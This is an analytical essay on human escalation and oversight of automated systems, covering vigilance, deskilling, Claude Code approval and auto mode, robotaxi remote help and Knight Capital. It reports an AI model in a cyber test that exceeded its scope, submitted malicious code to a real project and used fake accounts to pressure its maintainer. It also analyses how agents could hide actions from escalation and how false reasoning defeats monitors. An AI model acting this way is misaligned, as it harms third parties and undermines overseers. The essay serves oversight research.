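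However, the planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When students searched for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter appeared in the extra displays. A company that plants only familiar kinds of error may therefore do little to help its reviewers catch unfamiliar ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases worked no better than having two people read each scan.

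Making people slow down has been less effective. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to stop people from missing rare targets, including a forced delay before answering and eye tracking that showed searchers which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Raising people's motivation has worked better, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

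Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a phone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in attention during long watches, but urging people to concentrate had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe another early experiment in which a 30-second break every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

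## Does escalation weaken as systems improve?

When engineers automate a plant, they leave the tasks they can't automate to its operators. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this can make the operators' job harder. Someone who spends months watching an automatic process loses the fine timing needed to control it by hand. They then have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

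Knowledge fades as well, because people recall quickly only what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. Frequent alarms at least give operators practice, but the most successful systems rarely need anyone to step in, so they may require the most spending on training.

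Lack of practice is one of four ways in which escalation could weaken as systems improve:

| What changes | Effect on escalation | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| People get fewer cases to practice on | They correct fewer of the errors they receive | The same people do worse without the system than they did before they used it |
| People trust the system more | They approve without checking, or turn off requests | The same users catch fewer planted errors as they gain experience |
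| Each person looks after more systems | Requests wait longer or get less attention | Systems per person rise faster than requests per system fall |
| A company removes the human step to save time or money | Errors no longer reach a person | More actions run without approval, and more harm results |

None of these requires the system itself to get worse. In the formula H = N p h (1 − r c), r and c can fall along with the error rate p.

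### Losing skill through lack of practice

The most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically, but only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

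*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

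The study had no control group of doctors who never used the AI, so other changes could explain the drop. The biggest was a heavier workload. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, though he says they might have changed their habits.

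Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) says this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill and calls the study a "contested first signal". But doctors found so few advanced adenomas that the data can't rule out a drop in detection of nearly half.

Another result suggests that something besides unaided skill had changed. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, lower than the unaided rate before the AI was introduced. If the only change had been that doctors got worse at working alone, the AI should have made up for at least some of the decline. The patients may have been different, or the doctors may have become less attentive whether or not they were using the AI. The drop in unaided detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

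In a letter to the journal, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their effort to other parts of the job, and that this shift is harmful only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when the AI fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and two coauthors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

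A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI and 27.2% afterward, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Once they stopped using it, their results were about the same as before they started, after adjustment for differences between patients.

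The trial doesn't contradict the Polish study, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were alternating between working with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. This is only partly reassuring for escalation, which is closer to the Polish arrangement because people handle difficult cases while the system still does the rest. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline while AI was in use, although the doctors may have been improving with experience anyway.

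Evidence from other areas of medicine is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviewed the research on clinical reasoning and found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

Bainbridge's concern about later generations has more support. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students who practiced with GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions scored 17% lower on exams without it, according to *The enrichment paradox* (2026). Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did not show this decline. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help with 12 problems did better on them than people who worked alone, but once they lost the help, they solved fewer of the remaining problems and gave up on more.

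Such people may also look more capable than they are. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had participants solve logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist because weaker solvers asked more. The AI users' scores with help were also higher than what they could do without it. A company that judges its staff by their results with the system running could likewise overestimate how well they would do without it.

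These short experiments tested people who were still learning, so they don't show what happens to people who already have the skill. They are most relevant to people who start a job after a machine has taken over the easy cases and have to learn it from the hard ones.

### Growing trust

People may check a system less because they have become careless, or because it needs less checking. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled. Over the same period, employees' interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3, as we would expect with a better agent.

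That figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which also examined how customers' habits differ with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for newer users.

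One reading is that oversight erodes. Experienced users let far more actions go ahead unapproved, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that they still leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. An interruption also comes after the agent has started work, which may be too late if it has already deleted something. Many interruptions have nothing to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, but 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user already had enough help to continue alone.

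Anthropic prefers another reading, in which people move from approving actions to monitoring them. People who approve each step can reject an action when asked to approve it, so they rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to watch it and step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible in software development, where people can test the results and undo most changes. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift may be slower or different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. It also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that new users approve actions partly because the default settings required it.

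The two groups may also have differed from the start. The data cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may always have wanted fewer prompts.

The study therefore shows that experienced users approve fewer actions individually, but not that they catch fewer errors. Anthropic could test whether they do by planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous action in the same users' sessions early on and again months later, then comparing how many users stop it in time.

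Data from other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models are less encouraging. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both figures may be too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

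The agent's own questions may make up for some of this. Anthropic's detailed results show that Claude Code asks questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. CFA UK quotes Anthropic as using that figure to compare the agent's questions with users' interruptions on the most complex tasks. The agent also asks more often than users interrupt it, and its questions increase faster than their interruptions as tasks get harder. That is some evidence against erosion, since the agent consults people more where it is more likely to need them. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% offered the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

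### More vehicles per worker

Robotaxi companies have a reason to give each remote worker more vehicles because their fleets are growing. The world's commercial robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025 to about 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026).

It is hard to tell whether each worker is covering more vehicles. Waymo had about one agent on duty for every 43 vehicles in February 2026, but a figure from one date can't show a trend. In November it recalled 4,488 driverless vehicles. If it still had about 70 agents on duty then, that would be one for every 64 vehicles, but it may have hired more.

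A rising ratio isn't necessarily a problem, because better cars should ask for help less often. The time a worker spends on requests in each hour is

vehicles per worker × requests per vehicle per hour × minutes per request

Suppose each worker oversees 43 vehicles, each vehicle asks for help once every two hours, and a request takes one minute. The worker is busy for about 22 minutes an hour. If new software halves the number of requests per vehicle, the company can give each worker 86 vehicles without adding to their work. The worker still answers about 22 requests an hour, so they don't lose practice, although the requests may be harder.

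The difference appears when something affects every car at once. If a power outage makes each car ask for help every 10 minutes, 43 cars produce 258 minutes of work an hour, which takes more than four people. With 86 cars, it takes almost nine. The company has saved money on ordinary days by halving the help available per car in an emergency, and it wouldn't see this in average waiting times until the emergency came.

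The companies would therefore have to publish their request rates and waiting times during the busiest hours, and the number of vehicles per worker, to show whether escalation is weakening. Good remote help also matters more when a company removes the safety driver. Senator Markey's office argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a safety driver.

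### Replacing approval with an automatic check

Claude Code shows how a company can remove most human approvals within a year. By default, it used to ask users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported earlier in 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. The refusal rate had apparently fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%, but the two figures may cover different users and kinds of prompt, and the agent may also have proposed fewer bad actions.

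Many users had stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. As of June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Some of these rules allowed almost any command.

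On August 14, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model reviews risky actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user asked for. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user for permission. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps too.

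Removing the person could still reduce harm if the person wasn't catching much. In Anthropic's experiment, hired testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Since the testers let through about 86% and auto mode 11%, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands before more of them got through. Business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, which is far too small an increase to cancel the gain unless the extra work is far riskier.

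Auto mode did worse on real mistakes. In Anthropic's test of an earlier version, it missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test left out mistakes that nobody noticed. Replacing a reviewer who caught 95% of such actions with auto mode would more than triple the number missed, from 5 in 100 to 17. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of important systems.

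Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the system flagged in each mode. If, hypothetically, it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the overall rate of serious harm would be 6.3 per 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 10,000 auto mode sessions.

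The benefit also depends on who switches. Someone who had bypassed all checks gains a safeguard and loses nothing. But Anthropic didn't move people who had chosen their own default, and at most suggested that they switch. The new default therefore mainly affected people who had never changed the setting, some of whom may have been reading the prompts.

On the available evidence, auto mode probably reduces average harm for typical users, but its effect on the worst harm is less clear. It has prevented some large accidents, including one at Anthropic in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and delete jobs that were training AI models. But every user now relies on the same check, so a flaw in it can let the same kind of mistake through for all of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but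 wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has tried rewording the model's instructions but hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Keeping human approval on top of auto mode might not help much. In the experiment with hired testers, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and people refused only six of those.

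People may do better with the few requests that auto mode still sends them, since they miss bad actions less often when those actions aren't rare. But by then they may not have followed the work for hours. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A user whose agent has been running all afternoon may need about as long to decide whether to allow its latest blocked action.

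## Does failing at rare cases keep an agent from doing great damage?

If the incompetence claim is right, an agent that fails at unusual cases will rarely finish a long and destructive plan. Suppose a harmful plan has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability s, and a single failure ends the plan. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the plan is

s^n

At 99% reliability per step, the agent would complete a 500-step plan about 0.7% of the time. It would complete a 10-step task 90% of the time, so it could be useful in ordinary work and still almost always fail at long plans.

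Many large harms would take long plans. They may also take physical work that software can't do alone, such as buying and installing equipment. If an agent needs people for this, each of them can refuse or ask what the work is for.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous, but they say in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they are describing the median outcome, and they put no probabilities on their predictions. A catastrophe could be far from the median and still likely enough to matter. They recommend resilience, which means preparing institutions to adapt to effects nobody can foresee, rather than relying on the agents' incompetence to prevent a catastrophe. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they contrast resilience with trusting predictions or trying to prevent all harm.

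*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact, though it accepts that there is a gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably, and that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly. Both sides agree that AI is unreliable, but how much harm that unreliability prevents depends on what happens after a failure.

### When a failure doesn't end the plan

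The 0.7% figure assumes that an agent never recovers from a mistake, but software agents can often read an error message and try something else. Let f be the chance that a step fails, and v the share of failures that end the plan, either because the agent can't recover or because someone stops it. The chance of finishing is then

(1 − f v)^n

The table shows the results for 500 steps with a 1% failure rate.

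| Share of failures that end the plan | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| All | 0.7% |
| Half | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 61% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% |

Failures on rare cases are probably harder to recover from than a mistyped command, since the agent may not notice them or may try the same wrong idea again. So v could be high for these failures, but nobody has measured it for harmful plans.

Failures can also cluster. Suppose an agent never fails in nine environments out of ten and fails at 10% of steps in the tenth. Its average reliability is still 99% per step, but it would complete the 500-step plan about 90% of the time. The average success rate per step is therefore a poor predictor of how often an agent completes a long plan, unless failures are spread evenly.

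### Trying many times

An agent that fails can start over. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 500 independent attempts will succeed 99.3% of the time. Even the 500-step plan, with its 0.7% chance, would succeed at least once in 500 attempts about 96% of the time. Many copies of an agent can run at once, so 500 attempts need not take long.

Repeated attempts are less of a danger if failures get the agent caught. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and q is the chance that a failed attempt gets the agent stopped for good, the chance that it ever succeeds is

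p / (p + (1 − p) q)

With p at 1%, the agent eventually succeeds 91% of the time if one failure in 1,000 gets it stopped, 50% if one in 100 does, and 9% if one in 10 does. If the first failure always stops it, it succeeds 1% of the time.

Fraudulent messages, for example, have a low q. Most people who see through one delete it, and the sender can write to someone else. An attempt to sabotage a power station would have a much higher q, because a failure would probably bring in the police and lead other stations to tighten their security.

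An agent's need for human help also limits it less if the helpers don't know what they are helping with. A courier, a machinist and a programmer could each do an ordinary job without realizing that the three jobs together are dangerous, so they would have no reason to refuse.

The table summarizes how far unreliability limits different kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Does unreliability limit it? | Would one visible failure stop the agent? |
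|---|---|---|
| A single destructive action, such as deleting a database | No, because the failure is itself the harm | Yes, but too late |
| An error repeated at high speed, such as faulty trading | No, because the failure is itself the harm | Only if a person or an automatic control reacts in time |
| Many cheap attempts, such as fraudulent messages | Only slightly | Rarely |
| A long plan carried out entirely by software | Partly, depending on how many failures the agent can repair | Only if someone is watching |
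| A long, secret plan that needs equipment and people who know its purpose | Yes, strongly | Often |

The incompetence claim is persuasive for the last kind of harm, which includes many of the worst harms people imagine, but incompetence gives no protection against the first two kinds.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, a fault in automated trading software cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The software was conventional and had no goal beyond filling customers' orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

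The software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that tracked whether an old function had completed an order, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on the old function. When customers' orders arrived with that signal on August 1, the eighth server ran the old function and kept sending trades to the market without registering that it had already filled the orders.

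The software turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at the wrong price.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The emails were also a weaker safeguard than escalation, because the trading software didn't wait for a reply.

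Senior staff noticed large positions building up at the opening in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the trading, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Technicians then tried to fix the fault while the system was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

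If the positions grew at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. No person could have reacted that fast, but an automatic stop could have. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. The SEC also says a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the event.

Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes, which cost the company nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but didn't review its controls more broadly, and ten months later it lost about 60 times as much. In their example of the robot sent for paperclips, Narayanan and Kapoor assume that owners will respond to small failures before they trust a system with anything larger. Knight did respond to a small failure, but its narrow fix didn't prevent the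 larger loss.

### How quickly agents are becoming more reliable

Where unreliability does limit harm, the limit will weaken as agents improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this improvement with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success but only about one hour for 80%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66.

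If a model failed at a constant rate per hour of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For the 14.5-hour estimate, that would be 4.7 hours rather than one hour. Much of the gap may come from the curve that METR fits to its data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Applying both changes in full would give about 9.4 hours and 2.1 hours, which is much closer to the ratio expected from a constant failure rate. The remaining gap could mean that some tasks are much harder for a model than others of the same length, so its failures cluster on those tasks.

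*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out on November 20, 2026 and presents new results for public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. According to Cotra, the length of software tasks that leading models could complete doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Growth appears to have sped up recently, and Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months.

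If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. If the failure rate fell by the same factor, an agent that is 99% reliable per step would become 99.875% reliable. Its chance of completing a 500-step plan without a failure would rise from 0.7% to 54%. Failure at rare cases could therefore go from a strong limit on the damage an agent can do to a weak one within a year.

The pace of improvement is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, and whether this biased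 the doubling time remains untested.

Models' judgment seems to be improving more slowly than their coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. A harmful plan that depends on predicting how people will react may therefore stay beyond models' abilities for longer than one that consists mostly of writing code.

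Results on paid work are also mixed. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

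Tests like these may understate how much harm an agent could do, because a freelance project has to satisfy a client in every respect, while an attacker can use a crude program that works once.

### An agent that acts without asking

The failures in this section have so far been unintended, but an agent might also be able to recognize that people would object to an action and take it anyway. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, encountered something close to this in July 2026 while testing how well AI models carry out cyberattacks.

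The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

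Poor judgment contributed to the incident. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in the information it had gathered. A more accurate agent might have left them alone. The attack did depend on a person accepting the code, and the incompetence claim relies on obstacles of this kind. The model used the fake accounts to try to get that person's help without revealing what the code was for.

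Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model could tell that it was doing harm by replaying the situation in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

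With about four pieces of information added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would cause harm and was outside the exercise, but with all 16 pieces it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. Adding a section that told it not to attack cut attacks to 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 31%.

Six of the seven models compared, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked under conditions where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, was the exception, but it may have held back partly because it suspected that researchers were testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers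 intend.

It isn't clear that the models knowingly chose to do harm. Mythos 5 often claimed, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues think this fits "motivated reasoning", in which a model wrongly concludes that its way of completing the task is acceptable. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Some models may therefore never have considered the question during the task, even though they could answer it when asked.

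### Why the agent can't be the only trigger

An agent that decides when to escalate can avoid human review of an action by not asking for it. In the formula H = N p h (1 − r c), r is then zero for every harmful action the agent conceals, so the quality of the reviewers makes no difference for those actions.

A confidence threshold won't flag these actions either. It triggers a request when the agent is likely to fail at what it is trying to do, and an agent can be rightly confident that a forbidden action will succeed. In the off-switch game, an agent has a reason to ask only if it wants what is best for the person. Suppose an agent instead values an action at 10, whatever the person wants, and expects the person to refuse it 90% of the time. If it would accept the refusal, asking is worth 1 to the agent and acting without asking is worth 10. Asking is worth even less to an agent that is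 more certain of a refusal.

Such an agent could still have an excellent record of asking for help. If it escalated 1,000 difficult cases honestly and concealed one harmful action, it would have escalated 99.9% of the cases it should have. A developer who trusted that record would be relying on cases in which the agent had no reason to hide anything.

Escalation can still limit deliberate harm if something other than the agent triggers it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on July 28. The resulting investigation uncovered what the agents had done, without any of them having to report it.

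Developers could also have the software around an agent ask it before each risky action whether the action would harm anyone, and send worrying answers to a person. The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its behavior suggests that this would sometimes work. But it might well have failed in the original incident, because the model didn't usually give the right answer until the researchers had added about four pieces of information. A model could also lie to conceal its plan.

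Monitors that read a model's reasoning have a related weakness. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in another incident, which Anthropic investigated, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior, because the model's false reasoning would have made its actions seem justified. They want developers to build test environments that models can't escape even if they try, since this protection doesn't depend on what a model believes or says.

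An agent's mistakes can also expose a plan it is trying to hide. If it has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 500 steps, and a monitor catches half of its mistakes, it has about an 8% chance of finishing unnoticed. If the chance of a mistake at each step falls to 0.1%, the chance of finishing unnoticed rises to 78%. The monitor would therefore have to improve as the agent does to provide the same protection.

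## What makes escalation work under pressure?

A system won't ask for help with an action it is concealing or a problem it hasn't noticed, so something outside the system has to trigger human review. An operator can require approval for certain kinds of action, such as payments above $10,000 or the deletion of a whole folder, however confident the system is.

A separate trigger helps most when it catches errors that the system misses. Suppose a system flags 80% of its own errors, and a separate check flags half of all errors. If the check catches the missed errors as often as any others, the two together flag

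1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 90%

If the check catches only errors the system had already flagged, the total stays at 80% and the check adds only false alarms. The best measured example is Claude Code's checking model, which blocked many more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's own test.

Other limits require no judgment about the individual case. Manheim and Homewood cite automatic flight systems, which crews may use only within set altitudes, speeds and weather conditions, and infusion pumps, which have set dose ranges. For a software agent, the equivalents include spending caps, read-only access and a delay before any deletion takes effect. Such limits reduce h, the harm from an error that gets through, so they still help when every other safeguard fails. But a limit must be able to stop the system by itself, and Knight Capital's $2 million limit could not do that.

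Firm limits also obstruct legitimate work. A cap that stops a mistaken $1 million transfer will also stop a genuine one, which someone then has to approve another way. Making actions reversible can be less disruptive. Manheim and Homewood point out that banks sometimes discover a fraud late and still reverse the transaction, so they don't have to catch every fraud as it happens.

### A safe way to wait

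In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) lists what has to go right when a robotaxi meets an unfamiliar situation. The car has to reduce the danger before it calls for help and stay safe even if communications fail. The person who answers needs the authority to act, or a way to reach someone who has it.

Stopping is the usual way to reduce the danger, but a car that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance or cause a rear-end crash. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the industry standard for levels of driving automation to set minimum requirements for a "minimal risk condition". In his view, a car that keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits is at level 4, meaning it can stay safe without a human. A car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, is arguably only at level 3.

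A stricter minimum would probably make robotaxis more expensive. Companies might have to avoid roads with nowhere to pull over, and cars would need enough equipment still working after a fault to get out of the way.

Software agents can usually pause safely because nothing changes while they wait. Pausing is risky when a task is half finished, such as when an agent has canceled a flight but not booked its replacement. Developers can reduce this risk by having agents do the reversible steps first and ask before the first irreversible one.

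### Staffing for a surge

A company is unlikely to pay enough extra people to stand by for a power outage that makes every car request help at once. It could train other employees to answer requests in an emergency, or reduce demand by parking cars. Taking half the cars off the road would halve the number of people needed, but the company would lose fares and strand passengers. It has to start parking cars early, because they may need help to reach a parking place. In San Francisco's blackout, Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged.

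Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans for when communications are lost or remote workers and retrieval crews are overwhelmed. They want local officials involved because these officials often know the most about such emergencies but have the least power over the companies.

Organisations can save on staffing by having systems escalate less often when staff are busy. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which can adjust its AI customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight. Raising a threshold shortens the queue but lowers r, the share of errors that reach a person, and unusual cases may be most common during a surge.

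If people still can't keep up, they need a rule for which cases to handle first. Suppose one worker has to help three stopped cars, which takes a minute each. One car is blocking an ambulance and does 10 units of harm per minute until it is helped, while the others do 1 unit each. The total harm is 10 + 2 + 3 = 15 units if the worker helps that car first, and 1 + 2 + 30 = 33 units if the worker helps it last.

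Smith has seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and speculates that a similar problem contributed to Waymo's traffic jams. He also notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. The harm from leaving a car waiting should therefore include the delay to the cars it blocks, and a company that treats each request separately will miss that delay.

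### Which question should a person answer first?

Wang and colleagues study this problem for AI agents that share one busy person. Each agent's task is missing one fact, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept, and may include other work that doesn't depend on it. In each period, an agent can search old records for the fact or do its other work. It can also send the person a question, carry on while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The person is available in each period with probability a, and answers at most one question at a time. The goal is to minimize the total cost of delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

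Each failed search makes the next one less promising. If the records contain the fact with probability p, and a search finds a fact that is there with probability α, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

q(k) = p α (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p (1 − α)^k)

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the chance is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 4% for the fifth. An agent that has already asked and has no other work should keep searching while the person is unavailable, as long as

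q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

Here η is the penalty for getting an answer from the person, w is the penalty for each period of delay, and c is the penalty for each search. A successful search avoids both the need for the person's answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. With η = 1, w = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the agent should stop searching after five failures.

An agent with other work should sometimes ask sooner, because it can keep working while the person answers. In one example, adding one unit of other work raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, even though the agents with and without the extra work both behaved optimally. A company therefore can't tell how well its agents use people's time just by counting their questions.

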